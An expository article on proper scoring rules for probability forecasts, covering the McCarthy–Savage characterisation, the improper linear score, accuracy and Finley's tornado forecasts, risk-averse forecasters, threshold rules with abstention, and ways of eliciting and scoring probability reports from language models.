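# Proper scoring rules for probability reports over finitely many outcomes

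## What a probability report is and what makes a scoring rule proper

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecast by turning the probabilities given to the possible outcomes, and the outcome that occurs, into a number. Meteorologists devised the first scoring rules to measure how well their forecasts did. Economists use them to elicit people's beliefs. Among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgement Open grades its users with the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Statisticians also use scoring rules to fit models, and people who build or test language models can use them to grade the confidence those models state.

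A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster cannot expect a better score by reporting probabilities it does not believe. Many formulas that look fair do not meet this condition.

### One match, three reports

A *report* is the list of probabilities that a forecaster states for the possible outcomes of one question. The numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Suppose a football match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win, with true chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Here are three reports on the match.

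| Report | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Nearly flat | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The honest forecaster knows the chances and reports them. The overconfident forecaster correctly picks the most likely result but gives it a probability close to 1. The nearly flat report favours the home win by only a hundredth. All three reports give the home win the highest probability, so they differ only in the sizes of the probabilities.

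A single match is poor evidence about which forecaster is better. The overconfident report looks better whenever the home side wins, which happens half the time. The theory therefore uses averages.

### Expected scores and the definition of proper

A *scoring rule* gives the number S(p, i) to report p when outcome i happens. Authors differ on whether a higher or lower number is better. Waghmare and Ziegel treat the number as a penalty, so lower is better, and concede that "loss function" would be the better name. Here a higher score is better, and a *loss* is a quantity for which lower is better.

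Now let q be what the forecaster believes. Its *expected score* for report p is the average of the possible scores, each weighted by the probability that the forecaster privately gives to that outcome:

S(p; q) = q₁S(p, 1) + q₂S(p, 2) + q₃S(p, 3)

The report p can differ from the belief q. A rule is *proper* if, for every belief q, no report has a higher expected score than q itself. It is *strictly proper* if q is also the only report with the highest expected score. The condition must hold for every belief because an improper rule may still favour honesty at some beliefs.

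Properness alone is a weak requirement. A rule that gives a score of 1 for every report and outcome is proper, because no report scores better than the honest one, but it is useless, because every report scores the same. Under a strictly proper rule, the honest report has a higher expected score than any other.

Waghmare and Ziegel call two scoring rules equivalent when one equals a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. The forecaster's report doesn't affect that amount, so the same report is best under both rules, even if their formulas look quite different.

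Two exercises in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) illustrate consequences of the definition. The first is about honesty. A forecaster named Babur believes one probability but is tempted to report another, and under a proper rule he cannot expect to gain by doing so. The second is about accuracy. Babur reports what he believes but is mistaken, while Alice has the chances right. Over a long run of forecasts, Alice scores at least as well as Babur, and strictly better if the rule is strictly proper. This follows from the same inequality, with the true chances in place of q.

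Both readings assume that the forecaster wants the highest expected score. A proper rule does not guarantee honest reporting from a contestant who cares only about finishing first in a tournament, because a bold report that usually scores badly may give a better chance of winning.

### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives probability x happen in a fraction x of cases. For example, snow falls on 90% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster good, though people often assume it does.

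Suppose there are a thousand yes/no questions, half with a 0.9 chance of resolving yes and half with a 0.1 chance. One forecaster can tell the two kinds apart and reports 0.9 or 0.1 for each question. Another always reports 0.5. Both are calibrated, the second because about half of all the questions resolve yes, but the second forecaster's reports don't distinguish the likely questions from the unlikely ones. A strictly proper rule gives the first forecaster a higher expected score on every question, because only the first reports the true chance.

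Suppose many matches have the same chances as the one above, and a forecaster gives each of the three results a probability of one third every time. Exactly one result happens in each match, so events given a probability of one third happen a third of the time, and the forecaster is calibrated whatever the true chances are. The report (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) is also calibrated for these matches. Home wins happen half the time, and the events given 0.25 happen a quarter of the time on average, since their true chances are 0.3 and 0.2. Yet the report is wrong about both draws and away wins. An evaluator can catch both reports by checking each outcome separately, but the forecaster who always says 0.5 on the yes/no questions passes that check too.

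Failing the test is still informative. The overconfident report fails badly, because events it gives probability 0.98 happen half the time and events it gives probability 0.01 happen a quarter of the time.

### Paying for the probability placed on the outcome

The first rule that comes to most people's minds pays the forecaster the probability it placed on what happened:

S(p, i) = pᵢ

If the home side wins, the honest report earns 0.5 and the overconfident one 0.98. This is the *linear score*, and it is improper. Under the true chances the expected scores are:

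- honest: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38
- overconfident: 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.495
- nearly flat: 0.5 × 0.34 + 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.33 = 0.335

A forecaster who knows the exact chances and reports them has a much lower expected score than one who exaggerates them. The report (1, 0, 0) has the highest expected score, 0.5.

If the forecaster starts from the honest report and moves a small probability d from the draw to the home win, the payment rises by d in half of all matches and falls by d in three tenths of them, for an average gain of 0.2d. Each further shift of d brings the same gain, however extreme the report has become, so the forecaster keeps going until the draw has no probability left, and then does the same to the away win. Honesty is optimal under the linear score only when the forecaster is certain of the outcome or considers all the outcomes it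 has not ruled out equally likely.

The absolute loss is another form of the same rule. For a yes/no question with a reported probability r of yes, it is the distance between r and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), which equals one minus the probability placed on the outcome that occurred. An exercise in *Proper Scoring Rules* has students show that the expected loss is smallest at r = 1 whenever the chance of yes is above one half, and at r = 0 whenever it is below. This natural measure of error therefore encourages forecasters to report 0 or 1. With three outcomes, the absolute distances add up to 2(1 − p), where p is the probability placed on the outcome that occurred, so the incentive is the same.

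### The McCarthy–Savage characterisation

Which payments do push back enough? For finitely many outcomes there is a complete answer. A scoring rule with finite scores is proper if and only if someone can write it in the form

S(p, i) = G(p) + g(p)·(eᵢ − p)

where G is a convex function and g(p) is a subgradient of G at p. The symbols mean the following.

- p is the report, as a list (p₁, …, pₙ), and i is the outcome that happened.
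- eᵢ is the list with 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else, which is the report of someone certain of outcome i. For a draw it is (0, 1, 0).
- G attaches a number to every possible report. *Convex* means that a straight line between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. *Strictly convex* means that the line runs above the graph everywhere between its ends.
- g(p) is a list of n slopes. It is a *subgradient* if G(q) ≥ G(p) + g(p)·(q − p) for every q. The right-hand side describes a flat surface that touches the graph of G at p and never rises above it. Where G is smooth, the ordinary gradient supplies the slopes; at a kink there are several choices.
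- The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up.

For a yes/no question, G can be drawn as a U-shaped curve above a horizontal axis that shows the probability of yes from 0 to 1. Reporting r selects the line tangent to the curve at r. The forecaster receives the height of that line at 1 if the answer is yes and at 0 if it is no. A forecaster who believes the probability of yes is q therefore expects to receive the line's height at q. Every tangent lies on or below the curve, so the most the forecaster can expect is the curve's height at q. Reporting q achieves this maximum because it selects the tangent that touches the curve at q.

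The proof for n outcomes is the same picture in symbols. Average the formula over the belief q. The average of the lists eᵢ, weighted by q, is q itself, so

S(p; q) = G(p) + g(p)·(q − p)

If the forecaster reports p = q, the last term vanishes and the expected score is G(q). G is therefore the *expected score function*, the score that a forecaster expects when it reports what it believes. For any other report p, the subgradient inequality gives G(p) + g(p)·(q − p) ≤ G(q). No report has a higher expected score than q, so the rule is proper.

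If G is strictly convex, q is the only best report. Suppose a different report p did just as well. Then the flat surface that touches the graph of G at p would also meet it at q, so the surface would contain the straight line between these two points. Strict convexity puts the graph strictly below that line at the midpoint, but the surface never rises above the graph, which is a contradiction. If G instead has a straight stretch, a flat surface can touch it along the whole stretch, and all the reports on that stretch tie.

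Conversely, every proper rule has this form. For a proper rule S, let G(q) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with belief q. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of q. Because S is proper, G(q) is the largest of these linear functions at each q, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Let the slopes g(p) be the list of scores that report p receives under each outcome. Substituting G and g into the formula gives back S.

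The linear score shows how a rule can miss. An honest forecaster expects the sum of the squares of its probabilities, which is a perfectly good convex function. The trouble is with the slopes. The payments of the linear score correspond to slopes of p, while the sum of squares has slopes of 2p, so the surface cuts through the graph where it ought to touch it. Put in the right slopes and the formula yields

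S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

which pays double for the probability on the outcome and subtracts a charge that grows as the report becomes more concentrated. That charge is the missing push-back. (Up to sign and a constant this is the Brier score.)

A forecaster that believes q but reports p lowers its expected score by G(q) − S(p; q), the vertical gap at q between the graph of G and the surface that touches it at p. Statisticians call this gap the divergence of the rule. The convexity of G also explains the result for the calibrated forecaster who always said 0.5. That forecaster expects a score of G(0.5) on each of the thousand questions, while the forecaster who can tell the questions apart expects the average of G(0.9) and G(0.1). This average is at least G(0.5) if G is convex, and strictly greater if G is strictly convex.

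Some useful rules, such as the logarithmic score, give minus infinity to a report that assigned zero probability to the outcome that occurred. The graph of G is then infinitely steep at the edge, so it has no ordinary slope there. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, handles this by allowing infinite slopes, and shows that every convex function on the full set of reports still yields a proper rule. He also shows that the rule is strictly proper exactly when the function is strictly convex. He suspected that experts already knew this, but had found no formal proof.

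### Where the theorem came from

Brier (1950), writing from the US Weather Bureau, noted in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, largely because they could not agree on a scale of goodness. Waghmare and Ziegel credit him as the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. In a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951, the statistician I. J. Good suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and mentioned a connection with information theory. Statisticians trace the logarithmic score to the 1952 paper based on that lecture, *Rational Decisions* (reprinted as Good, 1992).

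Brier and Good each proposed a single rule, while John McCarthy studied all such rules together. His 1956 paper, "Measures of the Value of Information", contains the first clear statement of properness in its present sense, together with the characterisation for finitely many outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as one of paying a weatherman. The payment should first get the weatherman to reveal his actual probabilities. It should also get him to run, at his own expense, exactly those experiments that his employer would have chosen to pay for.

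McCarthy wrote that the solution amounts to selling the weatherman the business and adding a fair side bet on the weather. Given probabilities p, the owner of a business picks the action with the highest expected profit. That highest expected profit is a maximum of linear functions of p, so it is convex and can serve as G in the formula. The side bet adds amounts that depend only on the weather, so it doesn't change the incentives. Any decision under uncertainty therefore gives a proper scoring rule, though often not a strictly proper one, because different beliefs may lead to the same action.

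According to the letter, a reader named Gleason had found an error in the paper that affected the case of only two possible weather outcomes, but McCarthy had lost interest by then and never understood exactly what the issue was. This may be why credit for the theorem is divided. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, says that McCarthy stated the theorem and that Hendrickson and Buehler (1971) proved it in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. In their abstract, Hendrickson and Buehler describe generalising McCarthy's result with convex analysis.

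The theorem is also named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who saw probabilities as personal degrees of belief and scoring rules as a way to draw them out. His paper on the subject came out in December 1971. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a study of the paper's final section, notes that Savage had died suddenly on 1 November, and that the paper followed at least ten years of discussion with the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

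### Getting a report out of a language model

A human forecaster writes down a report, but with a language model the evaluator has to decide what counts as the report. There are three common ways to get one.

The most direct way to get a probability report from a language model is to read the probabilities it already computes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The evaluator labels the possible results of a match A, B and C, asks the model for a letter, and looks up the probabilities of the three letters. Suppose these are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The model has assigned the remaining 0.10 to other tokens, such as the first word of a sentence, so the evaluator divides by 0.90 and obtains (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). If the answers are phrases, the evaluator multiplies the probabilities of their successive tokens, and must then decide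 how to treat long phrases, which get small products, and how to combine different wordings of the same answer.

Token probabilities are primarily probabilities about text. Suppose that everyone who writes about such matches names the favourite when asked for a prediction. A model that predicted their writing perfectly would put nearly all its probability on A, although the home side wins only half the time. We can find out whether token probabilities also work as probabilities about the match by scoring them.

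Alternatively, the evaluator asks for numbers, and the model writes "50%, 30%, 20%". This works in any chat window and lets the model reason first. But because the numbers are generated text, a second run may give 55% for the first outcome, and the three figures may not add up to 100%, in which case the evaluator has to rescale them or reject the answer. People often ask only for one answer and the model's confidence in it, which leaves the rest of the distribution unspecified.

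The last way is to ask the plain question many times and count the answers. If 20 runs give 13 home wins, 5 draws and 2 away wins, the report is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). These shares have sampling error. With 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.11 for an answer the model gives half the time, and an answer it gives 5% of the time will be missing from all 20 runs more than a third of the time. The report then gives that answer a probability of zero, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if that outcome occurs. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before the model draws from them. With letter probabilities of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of home wins to about 0.66, and a temperature of zero gives the same answer every time, which makes the report (1, 0, 0).

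When the model answers immediately with a single letter at temperature 1, the share of samples giving each letter approaches that letter's token probability as the number of samples grows, so the two methods agree. They can differ if the model reasons before it answers, because token probabilities read after one chain of reasoning depend on that chain, while the counts average over many. For example, a chain that ends in "so the home side should win" may leave almost all the token probability on A, while in another run the model concludes that the match will be a draw.

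Waghmare and Ziegel give a version of properness that does not refer to belief, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a language model has beliefs. Suppose pairs of a question and its outcome are drawn at random. A rule is strictly proper exactly when the average score is highest only for reports that match, for each question, the distribution of outcomes given that question. This justifies averaging scores over thousands of different questions, each asked once. The answer to a question of fact, such as the capital of Australia, is not a matter of chance, so the relevant distribution there is over questions that the model cannot tell apart. If the model answers six in ten of them correctly, reporting a confidence of 0.6 gives it the best average score.

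A score therefore describes both a model and the method used to get its report. The same model may do well on its token probabilities and badly on the percentages it writes out, and a comparison between two models means little if the evaluator read token probabilities from one and asked the other for a number. Similarly, in training, a strictly proper rule applied to the written percentages rewards their accuracy but puts no direct pressure on how often the model gives each answer.

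## The rule that rewards only the most likely answer

The linear score equals the probability reported for the outcome that occurs, so it rewards exaggeration. One way to avoid this is to ignore the size of the probability. The *modal guess* of a report is the outcome with the highest reported probability. The *modal-guess rule* gives a score of 1 if the modal guess occurs and 0 otherwise. Statisticians also call it the zero-one score, and its average over many questions is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly.

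The rule needs a convention for ties. If k outcomes share the highest probability, the score is 1/k when one of them occurs, so the report (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) scores 1/2 after a home win or a draw and 0 after an away win. Always breaking ties in favor of the outcome listed first would also work. The score can't be 1 for every tied outcome, because a uniform report would then always score 1.

### Deriving the rule from G

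The McCarthy–Savage formula produces this rule from the function

G(p) = max pⱼ

which is the largest probability in the report. G is the maximum of n linear functions, one for each outcome, so it is convex. Where a single outcome m leads, G(p) is simply pₘ, and the list of slopes g(p) has 1 in place m and 0 everywhere else. At a tie the graph has a kink. One permitted choice of slopes there is 1/k for each of the k leading outcomes and 0 for the rest, since the average of k entries of a list never exceeds its largest entry.

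In both cases g(p)·p equals the largest probability in p, which is G(p), so two terms of the formula cancel:

S(p, i) = G(p) + g(p)·eᵢ − g(p)·p = gᵢ(p)

The score is the slope in place i: 1 if outcome i leads alone, 1/k if it shares the lead, and 0 otherwise.

The rule is therefore proper, which can also be checked directly. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is the probability that q gives to p's most likely outcome, or the average of those probabilities if several outcomes tie under p. No report can have an expected score above the largest entry of q, and the honest report achieves exactly that.

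Plenty of other reports earn it too, so the rule is not strictly proper. In the football match with chances 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the honest report, the overconfident report and the nearly flat report all name the home win, and each expects

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5

The three forecasters name the same result every time, so their totals are identical however many matches are scored. Raising the reported probability of a home win from 0.34 to 0.98 doesn't change the score, but changing the report from (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) to (0.33, 0.34, 0.33) cuts the expected score from 0.5 to 0.3.

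For a yes/no question, the graph of G is a V with height 1 at both ends and 1/2 in the middle. Each arm is straight, so all reports on the same side of 1/2 have the same tangent line and therefore receive the same payments.

### What the rule elicits

This rule rewards an honest forecaster only for naming the most likely outcome, which statisticians call the *mode*. As Resin (2023) explains in *From Classification Accuracy to Proper Scoring Rules*, a score for single answers elicits the mode if the answers with the best expected score are exactly the most likely outcomes. The zero-one score meets that condition. When several outcomes tie for most likely, the mode is the set of those outcomes, and naming any of them is equally good. To get the best expected score, the forecaster therefore has to identify a most likely outcome but doesn't have to report the correct probabilities.

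Under measures other than accuracy, the answer with the best expected score may not even be the most likely one. Resin gives an example with sets of labels, which might describe a photograph. The correct set is {dog, grass} with probability 0.28, or {dog, beach}, {dog, snow} or {dog, street} with probability 0.24 each. Accuracy favours {dog, grass}. The F1 score, a popular alternative, gives partial credit: it doubles the number of labels that the answer and the truth share and divides by the total number of labels in the two sets. The expected F1 score is 0.64 for {dog, grass} and 0.67 for {dog}, although {dog} has no chance of being exactly right. A classifier tuned for one of these measures will look worse than it should when judged by the other.

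Naming the mode is a special case of answering a multiple-choice question about an uncertain event, where the respondent picks one answer and receives a payment that depends on that answer and the outcome. Lambert and Shoham found necessary and sufficient conditions for payments that make the truthful answer the best one. According to a talk abstract from Caltech's Bray Theory Workshop, when there are finitely many outcomes and answers, payments can make the truthful answer strictly best exactly when the answers divide the possible beliefs into a *power diagram*. In a power diagram, each answer has a point and a number, and each belief belongs to the answer for which the squared distance from the belief to the point, minus the number, is smallest.

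The question "Which outcome is most likely?" passes this test. The points are the reports of certainty eⱼ, all assigned the same number. The squared distance from a belief q to eⱼ is 1 − 2qⱼ plus the sum of the squares of q's entries, so it is smallest for the outcome with the largest probability.

For some questions that sound just as simple, no payment rule gives every forecaster a reason to answer honestly. One is "Does any of the three results have a better than even chance?" Someone certain of a home win must strictly prefer to say yes, so yes has to pay more than no if the home side wins. The same argument applies to a draw and an away win, so yes pays more whatever happens. Everyone then says yes, including a forecaster who thinks all three results equally likely and should say no.

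### Finley's tornado forecasts

In 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day from March to May, he had forecast whether conditions would be favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes in eighteen districts of the central and eastern United States. He graded these as forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado". Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pools the results into one table.

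| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley scored his forecasts by the percentage that were correct. He was right 28 + 2,680 = 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that anyone could have scored 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

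Yet Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of his tornado forecasts and only 0.85% of the others, a ratio of about 33 to 1. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports from the same data that he caught slightly more than half of the tornadoes and that 72% of his tornado forecasts were false alarms. He scored worse than the constant forecast of "no tornado" because of those false alarms. On the 100 occasions when he forecast a tornado, he was right 28 times, and the constant forecast would have been right 72 times. That difference of 44 accounts for his whole deficit.

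Suppose Finley had instead reported a tornado probability of 0.28 on those 100 occasions and 0.0085 on all the others. These reports match the observed frequencies and separate the dangerous days from the quiet ones. But the modal guess is "no tornado" every time, so the rule gives them 98.2%, the same score as reporting zero throughout. For rare events in general, information that raises a chance from 1% to 28% may be very useful, but the modal-guess rule gives no credit for it because the chance is still below one half.

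Knowing the probability, and not just the most likely answer, matters a great deal when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. Resin notes that decisions based on the mode are then suboptimal. If a missed tornado does as much harm as 50 false alarms, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of a tornado exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. Finley's 72 false alarms and 23 missed tornadoes are then as harmful as 72 + 23 × 50 = 1,222 false alarms. Never forecasting a tornado would miss all 51, which is as harmful as 51 × 50 = 2,550 false alarms. Finley's forecasts therefore do less than half as much harm, even though they are less accurate.

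Finley's critics proposed replacements within six months. Gilbert's "ratio of success" removes the hits that random forecasting would produce, and gives Finley 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast and subtracted the share of tornado-free cases in which he had forecast one, which gives 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. Both measures give the constant forecast zero, which answers Gilbert's complaint. In Peirce's measure, a tornado forecast gains 1/51 if it is right and loses 1/2,752 if it is wrong, so forecasting a tornado raises the expected score whenever the chance of one exceeds 51/2,803, or 1.8%. That is a much better threshold than 50%. But it is still a single threshold, so a forecaster who thinks the chance is 2% gets the same credit for a hit as one who thinks it is 98%.

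The mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who had proposed his own measure, was harsher in 1888. In a passage that Murphy quotes, he thanked Finley for a striking illustration of "the worthlessness of such computations". He objected to averaging the percentages for two quite different classes of forecast, and he thought that subtracting the part due to chance from that average only made its worthlessness harder to see.

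### Where accuracy is the right measure

Doolittle's verdict is too strong as a general claim. Consider a machine that reads the handwritten digit on a parcel and sends the parcel down one of ten chutes. All wrong chutes are equally bad, so the best choice is the chute for the most likely digit, and the owner cares only about the share of parcels sent down the right chute. A strictly proper rule could rank this machine below one that misroutes more parcels but reports better probabilities, even though nobody will use those probabilities.

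The rule also works for systems that give no probabilities, and anyone can understand the result. Those are advantages if only the single answer will be used. The probabilities matter if someone will later weigh the consequences of an error, combine the forecast with other evidence or decide whether to check it.

A further argument for the rule applies when the forecaster is a person and the score is money. A scoring rule is proper if honest reporting maximizes the expected score, but most people also dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with an analyst who reports a probability r that a project will succeed and receives 100[1 − (r − x)²], where x is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This rescaled Brier score is strictly proper for someone who cares only about the average payment. If the analyst believes the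 chance of success is 0.75, reporting 0.75 pays either 93.75 or 43.75, for an average of 81.25. Reporting 0.5 pays 75 for certain, which a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer.

The modal-guess rule avoids the problem of risk aversion because it has only two possible payments. Anyone who prefers more money to less, however cautious, wants the best chance of the larger payment and gets it by naming the most likely outcome.

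Liu and Saona prove that for yes/no questions hardly any other rule has this robustness. They model a forecaster who values an amount of money z at −e^(−θz), where a larger θ means a stronger dislike of risk, and they ask which payment rules are proper for every positive θ at once. Only two kinds are:

- Every report strictly between 0 and 1 receives the same payments. These may depend on the outcome, but not on the report.
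- The rule pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome that the report favours occurs and a fixed lower amount if it doesn't, so that only the side of one half matters. A report of exactly one half counts as belonging to one side or the other.

In both cases, a report of exactly 0 or 1 must score the same as nearby reports when it is right, but may score lower when it is wrong. The designer's only extra freedom is therefore to penalize false certainty.

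The proof begins by letting θ grow, which makes the forecaster so cautious that only the worse of the two payments matters, so every report between 0 and 1 must have the same worst payment. If two reports have this worst payment under the same outcome and one pays more under the remaining outcome, nobody would choose the one that pays less, so their payments must be identical. There are therefore at most two different pairs of payments, one with the lower payment on yes and one with the lower payment on no. A very cautious forecaster picks the pair whose lower payment is less likely, which puts the boundary between them at a belief of one half. At that belief both pairs must be equally attractive, so their higher payments are equal too.

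Paying half for a tie adds a third possible payment, and this one is guaranteed. A risk-averse forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 may therefore report 0.5 to secure the half payment. When forecasters dislike risk, the designer should assign ties to one side or draw lots for the full payment.

The theorem concerns a single rule that must work for every θ. A designer who knows θ can instead choose payments whose values to the forecaster, rather than the amounts themselves, follow a strictly proper rule, which makes the honest report the only best one. The theorem also assumes a fixed payment for each report and outcome. Liu and Saona cite 2011 work by Lambert showing that a designer can elicit exact probabilities from a wide class of forecasters by making the prizes random. For example, the score can set the chance of winning a fixed prize, so that a forecaster who wants the prize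 maximises the expected score. For the football match, the modal-guess rule is still safe if ties are assigned to one outcome, by the argument from two payments, but the theorem covers only two outcomes and so does not show which other rules are safe.

This gives little reason to prefer accuracy as a scoring rule for language models. An evaluator who averages scores over a benchmark is not paying anyone, and a training procedure that maximises average reward is risk-neutral. In these settings, a strictly proper rule still gives an incentive to report honest probabilities.

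### Accuracy on language-model benchmarks

Many benchmarks for language models consist of multiple-choice questions with a single correct letter. If the evaluator takes the letter to which the model gives the highest probability, the benchmark score is the average score under the modal-guess rule. A score of 90% then means that the top letter was correct on nine questions in ten. The score is the same whether the model gave those letters a probability of 0.3 or 0.99. Lowering the temperature does not change it either, because the letters stay in the same order of probability.

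Often the evaluator instead samples one answer from the model at a temperature above zero and marks it right or wrong. The chance that the answer is marked right is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, so the expected mark is the linear score of the model's answer probabilities. A model that samples its answers in proportion to the true chances averages less than one that always gives the most likely answer, just as the honest football report scored less than (1, 0, 0). Training that rewards only correct answers therefore favours a model that puts all its probability on the most likely answer, and the shares of its sampled answers become useless as a probability report. If the evaluator takes the most common of many samples, the measure is close to the modal-guess rule again.

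The confidence a model writes beside its answers does not affect its accuracy. A model that gets 80% of questions right has the same accuracy whether it writes "99% sure" or "80% sure" beside each answer. Wrong answers and blanks both score zero, so a model loses nothing by guessing unless the benchmark penalizes errors.

Researchers who test language models on future events sometimes report accuracy, even though they usually have a probability for each question. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a version of accuracy that counts a probability of 0.5 or more as "yes" and anything lower as "no". They point out that this measure is not strictly proper, so it gives no incentive to report honest probabilities, and that it does not measure forecasting skill on events that are usually very rare or very common. They accept accuracy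 as a sanity check, but never as the primary metric on yes/no questions.

An example that Paleka and colleagues use against calibration also shows the problem with accuracy. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and the evaluator asks of each one whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. Neither ever reaches 0.5, so both answer "no" a hundred times and both score 99%. As in Finley's tornado table, always answering "no" scores well because the event is rare. If the evaluator instead asks a single question with a hundred possible answers, the modal-guess rule separates the forecasters. The first has a hundred-way tie and earns 1/100, while the second has a five-way tie and earns 1/5. Splitting the question into yes/no questions removes this difference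 in scores, which is a good reason for Paleka and colleagues to single out yes/no questions in their warning.

Their "never" is reasonable even for nearly balanced questions where the user only has to pick a side, because the evaluator already has the probabilities and rounding them to yes or no discards evidence. Accuracy is still useful for catching gross faults. If a forecasting system gets only 20% of evenly balanced yes/no questions right, someone has probably swapped the labels. On unbalanced questions, the evaluator should compare the system's accuracy with that of the best constant answer, as Gilbert did.

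## Rules that let the forecaster answer or abstain

A benchmark that marks answers only as right or wrong gives zero for both a wrong answer and a blank. A *threshold rule* scores a wrong answer lower than a blank. The designer picks a required confidence t between 0 and 1, and the forecaster either answers or abstains. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0.

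Suppose the forecaster believes that its best answer has a chance q of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

q(1 − t) + (1 − q)(−t) = q − t

Answering therefore pays exactly when q is greater than t. At q = t the two choices tie.

With t = 0.75, a right answer earns 0.25 points and a wrong one loses 0.75, so three right answers offset one wrong one. A forecaster that is 90% sure expects to gain 0.15 by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to gain 0.05. One that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.15, so it does better to leave the question blank, which scores zero.

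The same rule can be written with different scores. Multiplying every score by four gives 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank, as in exams with negative marking. Adding 0.75 to each original score instead gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for a blank. The best choice is the same in all three versions.

### What a single threshold reveals

To score a probability report with this rule, the evaluator enters the modal guess as the answer if its reported probability exceeds t, and enters a blank otherwise. Accuracy could not separate three reports on the football match: the honest one (0.5 for the home win), the overconfident one (0.98) and the nearly flat one (0.34). At t = 0.75, only the overconfident report is entered as an answer, and its expected score is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the 0 the other two get as blanks. At t = 0.4, only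 the nearly flat report is entered as a blank, and its score of 0 is worse than the expected score of 0.1 that the other two have.

The rule is proper because an honest report always leads to the choice with the higher expected score. It is not strictly proper. When t = 0.75, for example, stated confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same answer and the same scores. The expected score function, G(q) = max(0, q − t), is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, so the rule distinguishes between two beliefs only when they lie on opposite sides of the kink at t.

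For a yes/no question, "answering" can mean betting on yes, and "abstaining" can mean not betting. At t = 1/2, a forecaster that gives yes more than an even chance bets, and gets 1/2 if the answer is yes and −1/2 if it is no. Doubling these payments and adding 1 whenever the answer is no gives the modal-guess rule, whose score is 1 if the report favours the actual outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The added amount depends only on the outcome, so the two rules are equivalent except in how they treat ties.

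### Averaging over every threshold

A designer who wants to know the confidence itself can apply many thresholds at once. The forecaster states a confidence c in its answer, and the designer answers on its behalf at every threshold below c and abstains at every threshold above. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each threshold below c then contributes y − t and the others contribute nothing, so the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

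∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cy − c². Since y is 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and the expression can be rewritten as

y − (c − y)²

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) includes this derivation. The resulting score is one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to train language models in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

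The average is strictly proper for the stated confidence, unlike any single threshold rule. Suppose the forecaster's belief is 0.6 but it states 0.9. At every threshold t between 0.6 and 0.9, it must give an answer it should have withheld, which lowers its expected score by t − 0.6. These losses add up to 0.045, or 0.09 after doubling, which is the square of the 0.3 exaggeration. Understating also lowers the expected score, because the forecaster then withholds answers that were worth giving. The designer can also draw a single threshold at random after the forecaster has stated its confidence. The expected score is the same, so honest reporting is still best.

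Even this average measures only the forecaster's confidence in one answer. For example, the reports (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both give the first outcome the highest probability, 0.5, so they get the same score at every threshold.

### Every yes/no rule is a mixture of threshold rules

Weighting all thresholds equally gave a squared error, and other weights give other rules. For yes/no questions, under mild technical conditions, every proper rule is a weighted mixture of threshold rules plus an amount that depends only on the outcome. This result is usually credited to Schervish (1989), and Buja and co-authors developed it further in 2005.

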